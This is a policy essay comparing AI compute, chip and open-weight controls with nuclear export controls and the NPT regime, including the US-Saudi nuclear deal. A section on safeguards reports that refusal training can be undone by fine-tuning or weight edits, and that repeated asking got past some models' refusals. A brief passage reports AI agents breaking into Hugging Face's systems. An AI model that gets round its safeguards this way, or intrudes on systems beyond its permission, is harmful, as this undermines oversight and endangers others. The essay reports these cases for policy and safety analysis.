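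Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) discuss laws that require reports or extra care above a compute threshold. They treat distillation, inference, fine-tuning, and the expansion of an existing model into a larger one as gaps in these thresholds. The gaps would be more serious in an outright ban on training above a certain size, the kind of agreement Barnett has in mind. As efficiency improved, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspect ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably no longer be feasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophic model.

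Barnett concludes that governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research into training methods. They could track the researchers able to advance the field, who are still fairly few, and interview them regularly about their work. This would turn a control on hardware back into a control on knowledge. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, since the United States got its allies to classify centrifuge research only after Zippe's reports had reached the libraries. Barnett also admits that the interviews would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

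### A lead without a ceiling

Better methods also help whoever has the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who spends as much as before gets a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and others reach it later.

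A simple calculation gives the length of the delay. Suppose that a leader has *R* times as much compute as a follower, that both use the same methods, and that the follower's compute does not grow. The follower reaches the leader's present capability after

delay in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

With a hundredfold advantage in compute, the delay is 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and two years at tenfold. If tighter export controls widened the advantage to a thousandfold, they would add 2.1, 1.3 and 1.0 years respectively. For each further year of delay, the suppliers must multiply their advantage again by *g*, the factor by which efficiency improves each year, so each added year is harder to achieve than the last.

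Later evidence mostly supports the claim that compute preserves a lead. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the leading models' performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold among those models in their data. Shared improvements in method contributed far less.

Some methods also give a bigger advantage at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer with an older network design. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute at 10^15 FLOP, but only one twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10^16. These training runs are tiny by current standards, but if the pattern continues, the owner of the largest cluster gains the most from a published idea. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar finding by researchers at the University of Chicago, that the field's most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop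 and test.

However, a lead in training compute doesn't always bring a lead in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used the most training compute of any model in Mertens and colleagues' data. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, it ranks slightly below o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released months earlier. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities rose over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Chip controls may still slow a rival in such a period, because reinforcement learning, inference and experiments all need chips. But officials couldn't judge the lead by comparing the sizes of training runs.

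Pilz and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have little room to improve and everyone else catches up. The leader's better model also may not help with defence. A government with an excellent model of proteins might still be unable to find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

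### Is there an all-or-nothing point?

If controls can only preserve a lead, their value depends on whether a lead is enough. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old and crude one transforms its position. The value of AI, by contrast, is "continuous, not binary", because it rises gradually with performance. Export controls can therefore give a country time in which it might extend its lead, but they can't keep AI from others. The commentary recommends international standards bodies as a better model than the IAEA.

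The argument is broadly right about nuclear weapons. States with an atomic bomb went on to build hydrogen bombs and larger arsenals, so later steps were valuable too, but none mattered as much as the first. The argument is also right about most uses of AI in business and government, where a somewhat better model gives somewhat better results.

It works less well for terrorism and other misuse, where a group does not need to be ahead of anyone. If a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, it would be useful to the novice even if governments had better models. The risk then depends on a fixed capability, and the compute needed for that capability falls every year. The commentary accepts that this risk should be taken seriously, though it says nobody yet knows whether it is real. Some specialised systems have never needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold,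 which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

One particular skill can also improve fairly suddenly even when average progress is gradual. As language models grew, some went quickly from failing at three-digit addition to managing it, while their general performance rose smoothly. Pilz and colleagues add that most such thresholds are rapid but continuous improvements rather than true jumps. A rapid improvement could still surprise a regulator who reviewed the rules every few years.

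The commentary itself allows one exception, that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its creator a lasting advantage, although it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this could happen. AI systems that took over AI research would find more efficient methods and use them to create better AI researchers, so AI would improve faster and faster on the same chips. Limits on hardware would then no longer hold back capability, and very dangerous abilities might appear before anyone had prepared for them.

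The process would accelerate if doubling total research effort more than doubled efficiency, because each round of improvement would make the next one quicker. If efficiency less than doubled, the process would gradually die out. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Epoch AI's essay argues that a shortage of compute would probably prevent runaway growth, because many advances seem to help only in larger training runs. It still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year at about 15%. Such an improvement would reduce the 32,000 chips in the example above to less than one.

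A threshold of this kind would bring the stakes of AI much closer to those of nuclear weapons. Even a lead of a few months might be decisive, so controls that only delayed a rival could be well worth having. But they would be harder to design than nuclear controls. The IAEA defines "significant quantities" of nuclear material, roughly the amounts needed to make a bomb, but nobody can say how many FLOP it would take to train a system that could do AI research by itself.

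## What can compute controls do once model weights are public?

A government limits training compute to stop people from making a dangerous model. If a developer makes one anyway and publishes the weights, the limit no longer does much, because anyone can download the weights and skip the training. Sastry and colleagues themselves see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights and say it could undermine controls on hardware, a point Hatz repeats.

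Once a model's weights are public, little work remains for someone who wants to use it. Readers of the Smyth report learned how the bomb factories worked, but they still had to build their own. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a credible bomb from library books without having the plutonium to build it. In AI the hard step is training, and Sastry and colleagues point out that a person with the weights and moderate machine-learning skills can skip it.

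They conclude that developers need strong security against theft, and that governments should set up controls before highly capable weights are widely available. Tightening nuclear controls late could sometimes still work because inspectors could remove centrifuges or uranium, but a late rule on weights would come into force after copies already existed.

### Design, material or weapon?

Weights have three plausible nuclear counterparts: a weapon design, enriched uranium and a finished weapon. Four practical questions help to choose between them.

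| | Can people copy it cheaply? | Does use consume it? | Can anyone take it back? | Does it work without another scarce input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Yes | No | No | No, it needs fissile material |
| Enriched uranium | No | Yes | Yes, if they can find it | No, it needs the rest of the weapon |
| Finished weapon | No | Yes | Yes, if they can find it | Yes |
| Published weights | Yes | No | No | Nearly, since a few chips are enough |

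A developer can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, just as *The Progressive* could not have recalled Howard Morland's 1979 article on hydrogen bomb design once subscribers had it. But building a weapon from a published design also requires fissile material, while running a model from published weights requires only a small number of chips, which people can rent by the hour.

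Enriched uranium is a better match for weights that a developer keeps on its own servers, because both are the product of an expensive step and can be guarded. The comparison fails once the weights are published. A thief who takes 25 kg of uranium has only that amount to pass on, and the owner has lost it, but someone who downloads a model can pass on a thousand copies and still have the original.

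Calling weights a finished weapon conveys that they are ready to use, but it exaggerates in other ways. Unlike a weapon, a capable model has many purposes. Sastry and colleagues note that people can narrow down the likely uses of enriched uranium much further than those of a capable model. The description also fits some harms better than others. In a computer attack, the model can both write and run the malicious code, but with a pathogen it can only advise, and the user still needs a laboratory, materials and the tacit knowledge that comes from hands-on practice.

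Published weights are as easy to copy as a design and nearly as ready to use as a finished product. Nuclear officials don't face this problem because plutonium can't be copied.

A licence doesn't give the developer much control either. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3 under its own licence, which lets people use, modify and distribute them. According to TechInformed, certain businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large products must carry its branding, but neither condition applies to internal use. These terms protect Moonshot's business, and even a licence that banned misuse would only be a promise, like India's assurance about the CIRUS reactor.

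### Fitting a model on one server

To run a model at a useful speed, its operator normally loads all the weights into the chips' memory. The space they take is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train with 16 bits per weight. Anyone can then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat. Moonshot gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights.

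| Bits per weight | Model with 1 trillion weights | Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 5.6 TB |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2.8 TB |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 1.4 TB |

A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 TB of memory. Kimi K3 fits on one such server at 4 bits per weight, with memory left for the text it is processing, and needs two at 8 bits. A model with a trillion weights fits on one at 8 bits, and at 4 bits it fits on eight of the older H100s, which have 640 GB in total.

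An outsider needs little more than the weights and some servers to run a public model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It ran the 8-bit version, in which the weights are rounded, on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's service. To check that the rounding had not noticeably harmed the model, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two tests.

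Training takes far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in Moonshot's series, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If each H100 achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier examples, about 1,900 chips could do this in 90 days. A single server with eight H100s would need 57 years. The newer K3 probably took more compute, but anyone who downloads it does not have to repeat the training.

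Someone willing to wait for smaller models to catch up may not even need a server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A rule that tracked every eight-chip server would therefore miss a growing number of capable machines.

### Why safeguards come off so easily

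A company that keeps its weights private can train the model to refuse harmful requests and surround it with other defences, such as software that screens conversations and staff who ban abusive customers. These other defences operate on the company's servers, so they don't apply to people who download the weights.

A model's refusals come from its weights, which anyone who has a copy can change. Training a model to refuse alters how it responds to certain requests without erasing what it knows about the subject. This training is small compared with the enormous run that gave the model its knowledge, and a little further training can undo it. CAISI notes that people can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" in its July 2026 study of models' hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier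 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Attackers may not have to go to this trouble. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions that CAISI sent it, but none of ten tasks that involved writing working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the model with its refusal training intact, so a user could get at least this much help from it.

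A developer could make misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Someone who downloads the model would then have to teach it the subject, which takes more data and compute than training it to stop refusing requests. This approach is more promising for a specialised subject such as virology than for hacking, because finding software flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

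### How far behind are open models?

So far the most capable models have been closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. New capabilities therefore reach open models after a delay, which several groups have measured.

Epoch AI's figure comes from its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. To allow for uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly resampled the test results and used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If its score had to be higher outright, the average gap was six months.

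AISI tested only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months between open and closed models, so the gap had narrowed.

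Later figures are mixed. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could grow to nine months. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores, and got 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

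| Source | What it compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on a long attack |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
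| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public set of programming problems, but 36 points behind on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private. The private test may also just be harder, but Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 rivalled much newer closed models at coding did not hold up on it. The leading companies also sometimes hold back their best models, which outsiders then can't include in a comparison.

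A single test can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller still. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware reported that in the same month Kimi scored 47 on a broad index where the leading closed model scored 65. AISI adds that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

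Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the lead that chip controls seem to offer. On the assumptions in the previous section, a hundredfold advantage in compute keeps a follower two to four years behind if the follower has to train its own model. But if someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model after six months, the follower needs only enough chips to run it.

AISI treats the delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. But a published fix protects users only after they install it. In October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI estimates that each attack cost roughly $1,000. Six months' warning is useful to a browser maker that can update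 its users within weeks, but much less useful to a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated in years.

### What governments can still control

Publishing a model doesn't give anyone the chips to train the next one. American officials recently tightened their rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its next models because it had less access to advanced chips. This suggests that export controls can slow open releases as well as closed ones, but the evidence is weak because the delay is unconfirmed and American companies were making distillation harder at the same time. DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

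Training controls would have to reach fairly small projects. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a seventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. At the rate used earlier, that is about 3,100 H100s running for 90 days. The estimate is too uncertain to say whether the model falls below the EU threshold, but a control aimed only at the very largest clusters would probably miss it.

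Compute also limits how many copies of a published model can run at once. Someone with one suitable server can run one copy of a model like Kimi K3, which can answer several users at a time. A government with the cluster of 20,000 chips described earlier could run about 2,500 copies if each took eight chips. This limit matters for harms that grow with the amount of work, such as watching a whole population or attacking thousands of companies at once, but it gives no protection where one good answer is enough to cause harm.

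Small-scale use is already cheap. AISI used advertised prices to estimate the cost of one attempt at its simulated network attack. The estimate was $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. For the closed models in the comparison, it was about $85. An attacker with $10,000 could make more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2.

Cloud companies could check who rents their chips. Under one proposal Ansari describes, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A customer could avoid this by splitting the work among several companies. The thresholds also suit training much better than inference. The 2023 US order applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 12,500 servers with eight H100s each. Officials could lower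 the limit to a single server, but they would then monitor universities and small businesses. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

The best moment to intervene is before publication. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the most recent leading models at hacking. According to TechInformed, the institutes also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This failure would have been a reason to delay publication if the model had been more capable.

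Eleven days is very little time to test a model, and testing doesn't give a government the power to stop its release. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of some leading closed models. It has reportedly left out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If the aim is to catch mistakes that nobody can undo, open models need review more than closed ones, because a company can still correct or withdraw a closed model after release.

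Developers can also protect the weights they don't publish. Stolen weights would help a rival more than the papers Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, because Soviet designers still needed four years to build a bomb, while a thief with suitable chips could run the model the same day. The accounting that inspectors use for plutonium would not reveal the theft, because copying the weights leaves the owner's file in place and the "material unaccounted for" would be zero.

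A model's size gives its owner some protection against theft. At 8 bits per weight, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes 37 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but 62 hours at 100 megabits a second. A developer that tightly limits the data leaving its servers therefore has longer to notice a theft in progress, and it can still serve customers because answers are tiny compared with the weights. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying out the whole file on a portable hard drive.

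Theft is less damaging than publication if the thief keeps the weights private. A foreign intelligence service would probably do that, so only one more government would have the model. If a thief posted the weights online, the effect would be the same as if the developer had published them.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of open release point first to its ordinary benefits, which AISI also accepts. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. It can also adapt the model to its work and keep using the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a company selling access can change or withdraw a model at any time. Researchers also need the weights for some safety work, including part of AISI's own, because they have to look inside the model. Bomb-grade uranium has far fewer civilian uses, so governments gave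 up much less by restricting it.

On security, supporters of open models answer that defenders can use them too. When OpenAI's AI agents, running on a closed model, broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right about different defenders. A technology company with its own engineers gains a lot from a model it can adapt, but most organisations rely on others to fix their software.

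Another reply is that a new open model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available. This is a good argument for most releases, but it doesn't cover the first open model to reach a dangerous level, and once that model is out, developers of later ones can use the argument too. The added danger also depends on whether closed models would have given attackers the same help. They sometimes would, because users can trick them, but their owners can watch for this and cut off those users' access.

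Open release also keeps a few companies and governments from controlling all the best AI. Sastry and colleagues themselves list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. A rule that let only approved companies hold capable weights would make that risk worse. But the benefits of openness don't depend on publishing the most dangerous models. A government could permit nearly all releases while testing the few that go beyond what is already public.

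A policy against releasing dangerous models would need very wide agreement, because a single developer that publishes one makes it available at once to anyone with a suitable server, including people in countries that had forbidden its release. A nuclear supplier that ignores the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines can equip only one customer at a time, and the other suppliers may still persuade it to cancel the sale.

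## Will suppliers and buyers accept the controls?

Export controls cost sellers money and give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. They last only while enough supplier and buyer governments prefer them to the alternative. The nuclear rules have lasted half a century, partly because a treaty promised the buyers something in return.

### What Article IV promises

States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT agree not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their civil nuclear work. In exchange, Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members must also help one another do so by exchanging equipment, materials and information.

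Article IV doesn't mention enrichment, and governments have argued about it ever since. A member that builds its own enrichment plant and opens it to inspectors breaks no rule, but that doesn't mean anyone has to sell it one. Suppliers rely on this difference when they say export controls are compatible with the treaty.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) show the tension between respecting buyers' rights and controlling enrichment technology. Under paragraph 7, the special rules for enrichment exports may not take away the rights of states that meet the group's criteria, yet suppliers should avoid sharing design and manufacturing know-how as far as they can and seek terms that stop the buyer from copying the plant. Elsewhere, the guidelines direct suppliers to encourage buyers to get fuel services on the commercial market and to accept a multinational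 plant instead of a national one. A buyer in good standing can therefore expect reactors and fuel, but has much less chance of learning to make the fuel itself.

### Is it a cartel?

French diplomats worried in 1975 that the suppliers would look like a cartel, and critics still describe them that way. AI Frontiers calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" that lets some countries have nuclear energy and keeps the materials from those determined to build weapons.

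An ordinary cartel holds back supply to push up the price. Most nuclear trade doesn't look like that, since the members compete hard to sell reactors. The trade they govern is worth about $15 billion a year, according to Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* He cites a finding that almost all refused export licences were for states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. (This doesn't count buyers who never applied because they knew what the answer would be.)

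The complaint is much stronger for enrichment and reprocessing, where the governments that restrict the technology often have plants that could lose business, as France did in 1975. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011) described the 2011 criteria as a compromise with states that feared discrimination by the countries doing nearly all the world's commercial fuel processing. American officials also had political motives. A July 1974 State Department paper, published by the National Security Archive, warned that the spread of nuclear capabilities would give other nations a "sense of greater independence" and reduce American influence.

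The danger from enrichment plants is still real. But a buyer can't easily tell whether a supplier is refusing to sell for security or commercial reasons, and the supplier may not be able to tell either. The suppliers' best answer is to apply the same rule to every buyer, whether or not it is an ally, but they have a poor record of doing so.

### India's exemption

India called the Nuclear Suppliers Group an unjust cartel for three decades. India had never joined the NPT, and it tested weapons openly in 1998. The United States had persuaded the group to adopt the full-scope safeguards rule of 1992, and suppliers should not have sold India reactors or fuel under that rule.

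In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from that rule. President George W. Bush wanted a strategic partnership with India as a counterweight to China, and civil nuclear trade was part of the offer. Hibbs writes that Washington had to pressure some members directly, because it was asking them to set aside a rule it had proposed itself.

Supporters argued that India was a responsible democracy that had not shared its weapons technology. They also said India would never give up its bombs, so it was better to get more of its civil reactors under inspection than to have no agreement. Critics replied that India was getting the benefits of the NPT without its obligations. Imported fuel for India's power stations would also free its own scarce uranium for weapons. Both arguments have some force, but the critics were right about the precedent. A government deciding whether to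 stay in the NPT could see that a country which stayed out, built the bomb and waited had got most of the same nuclear trade as members.

No US company has sold India a reactor since the deal, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for tighter nuclear controls. Hibbs blames India's rules on who pays after an accident more than its position outside the NPT. India gained more from the deal, signing cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier countries. It runs little risk of losing the exemption, because all the members would have to agree to withdraw it.

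The exemption also made it harder to object to other sales. China has kept exporting power reactors to Pakistan despite protests from many members, claiming that the contracts predate the 1992 rule. Since 2016 both India and Pakistan have wanted to join the group whose controls they used to evade. China won't admit India unless the criteria would also make it possible for Pakistan to join, and neither country has been admitted. India's change of mind suggests that it objected more to being excluded from the cartel than to the cartel's existence.

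### The Saudi agreement

The group at least approved the exemption for India. In July 2026 the United States signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia. The agreement could lead the United States to depart from the group's rules on enrichment, which American diplomats had spent years persuading other countries to accept.

Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT and has no enrichment plant, and the Arms Control Association knows of no evidence that it has broken the treaty. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". Earlier US administrations wanted the kingdom to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and to adopt the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections. The United Arab Emirates had accepted the first condition in 2009, a commitment that became known as the gold standard. The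 Saudis refused, and the Trump administration dropped both conditions.

The agreement doesn't itself transfer any enrichment technology. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If they then agree in writing, the United States could supply a plant limited to 5% uranium-235, and a further study could raise the limit to 20%. The suppliers' criteria would apply to that transfer:

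| What the guidelines ask for | Saudi Arabia's position |
|---|---|
| NPT membership, in full compliance | Member, with no evidence of a violation |
| Full safeguards in force | Yes |
| An Additional Protocol or, "pending this", other safeguards approved by the IAEA's board | No protocol; a US-Saudi safeguards agreement that the board must approve |
| Effective export controls | The US government's own assessment says it lacks comprehensive ones |
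| No enrichment above 20% | Limited to 5%, or 20% after another study |
| A plant the buyer can't copy | Reportedly a sealed plant that the United States would build and run |

The dispute is mostly about the third row. Counting the US-Saudi safeguards agreement as the row's alternative to a protocol stretches the wording, because "pending this" suggests that a protocol is on its way, and the Saudis have declined to adopt one. The alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which have no protocol but have long kept a joint system for checking each other's nuclear material. A defender of the deal could reply that the IAEA will carry out the Saudi inspections and its board has to approve them.

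The substitute is also narrower than the protocol. It covers only places where the two countries work together. Inspectors can visit those sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and if a visit doesn't settle a question, the two governments must consult the agency about what to do next. As the Arms Control Association reads the text, the agency could not demand to see a suspicious building elsewhere, and uranium mining that the Saudis do alone would not be covered, both of which are gaps the protocol was written to close.

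The export-control condition has attracted less attention, but it may be nearly as hard to get around. Under the guidelines, the buyer should already have effective export controls of its own, so that the technology doesn't leak to a third country.

The next step after the study is unclear. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study goes against enrichment, the Saudis may pursue it after ten years, alone or with another partner. The terms may be in two side letters that the administration has classified.

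### The case for selling anyway

The administration's main argument is competition. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that without the agreement Saudi Arabia could have turned to China or Russia. He said the United States would "have to adjust individual deals to that reality", according to KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*. An expert at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that American involvement secures Saudi cooperation on nonproliferation, which a sale by a rival might not. Money is also at stake, since the Saudis are expected to buy American AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars.

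Rafael Grossi of the IAEA has called the inspection terms satisfactory. His opinion matters because his staff would carry out the inspections, but he also needs the cooperation of both governments.

The Arms Control Association answers that Russia and China also belong to the suppliers' group and have not sold the Saudis enrichment technology, despite years of nuclear cooperation. Russia has a commercial reason not to, because it likes to sell a reactor together with fuel for the reactor's lifetime. This answer is good for enrichment but weaker for ordinary reactors, which Russian and Chinese companies have both bid to build. But Washington could have competed for the reactors without opening the question of enrichment.

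Other buyers will ask for the same terms. *What We Know About the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Leber and Menton, 2026) reports that the Emirates' agreement lets them reopen their restrictions if a neighbour gets a more generous deal. South Korea is already negotiating with Washington over enrichment that would not use American technology. Menton doubts that a serious study would favour a Saudi enrichment plant, since countries with far bigger nuclear programmes have found it cheaper to buy fuel. If she is right, the United States may have weakened the rule to allow a plant that Saudi Arabia never builds.

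The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) is right to pose the charge in its title as a question. The United States would break with the guidelines only if it approved a transfer on these terms, which is at least two years away.

As of early December 2026, the agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it. The administration had sent it to Congress on 24 August. Senators expected to vote on a resolution of disapproval on 3 December or the following week, and aides from both parties thought the vote would be close, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Trump could veto the resolution even if both houses passed it.

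Two things could still hold up the deal. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, but this condition is not in the deal's text and the Saudis have not accepted it. The Democrats also won both houses of Congress in November, as AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes, and take over in January. The sponsors of the resolution to block the deal have promised to keep trying to stop it or add restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

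In both cases the United States, which had done most to write the rule, wanted an exception for a country it wanted closer ties with. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the other members could only argue. The guidelines still had some effect, because American officials had to ask for India's exemption and, in the Saudi case, negotiated a substitute for the protocol when they could have asked Saudi Arabia for nothing.

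### A rival outside the group

Kissinger's advisers assumed in 1974 that the Soviet Union, America's main enemy, should join the suppliers' talks from the start. The two governments agreed on very little, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the controls were aimed at other countries.

American controls on AI chips are aimed at a rival, China. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips, and the government would normally refuse it. The closest Cold War precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc until 1994. CoCom's controls may have slowed Soviet industry, but nobody expected the Soviet Union to help enforce them.

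The chip rules work by setting a performance limit. Under the version of October 2023, officials score a chip roughly as

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

and a score of 4,800 or more puts the chip under control. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. For the Chinese market the company designed the H20, which manages 148 trillion and scores about 2,400. But it gave the H20 fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference. The chip was therefore poor at training for its price and quite good at running models, and the rule did not at first cover it.

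Washington has since changed its mind about the H20 twice, and then allowed sales of the H200, which has the H100's score and more memory:

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the top AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold China versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | A limit on performance whatever the speed of the links | Nvidia designed the H20 |
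| April 2025 | A licence for the H20 as well | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case, with the government taking 25% | By late February Nvidia had no revenue from them |

Shipments did not recover when the US allowed sales again. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before or just as the licence rule took effect. In the three months to October, when sales were legal again, it sold about $50 million. In February 2026 the company told investors that Washington had approved small numbers of H200s for Chinese customers, but said it didn't know whether China would let them in.

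Taking a share of the revenue also weakened the American case for the controls. A government that believes a chip threatens its security has no obvious reason to allow the sale for a fee. Buyers who already suspected that the controls were about commercial advantage could cite the fee as evidence.

Some allies have adopted similar controls. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the essential equipment, tightened their export rules in 2023 after American lobbying. China was already unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines, and the new Dutch rules also covered some older ones. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to its own control list in 2025. The coalition is fairly effective because a handful of governments can control the best equipment. But it is not a suppliers' group with common guidelines, and the allies have mostly reacted to decisions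 made in Washington.

The closest thing to a worldwide system of AI chip controls lasted four months. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups: 18 close allies that could buy freely, rivals that could buy nothing, and everyone else, with limits on how many chips they could import. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group and protested. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it. The countries in the middle group had never agreed to the rule. The NPT also divides countries into classes, but its members signed it, and Article IV promised those without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return.

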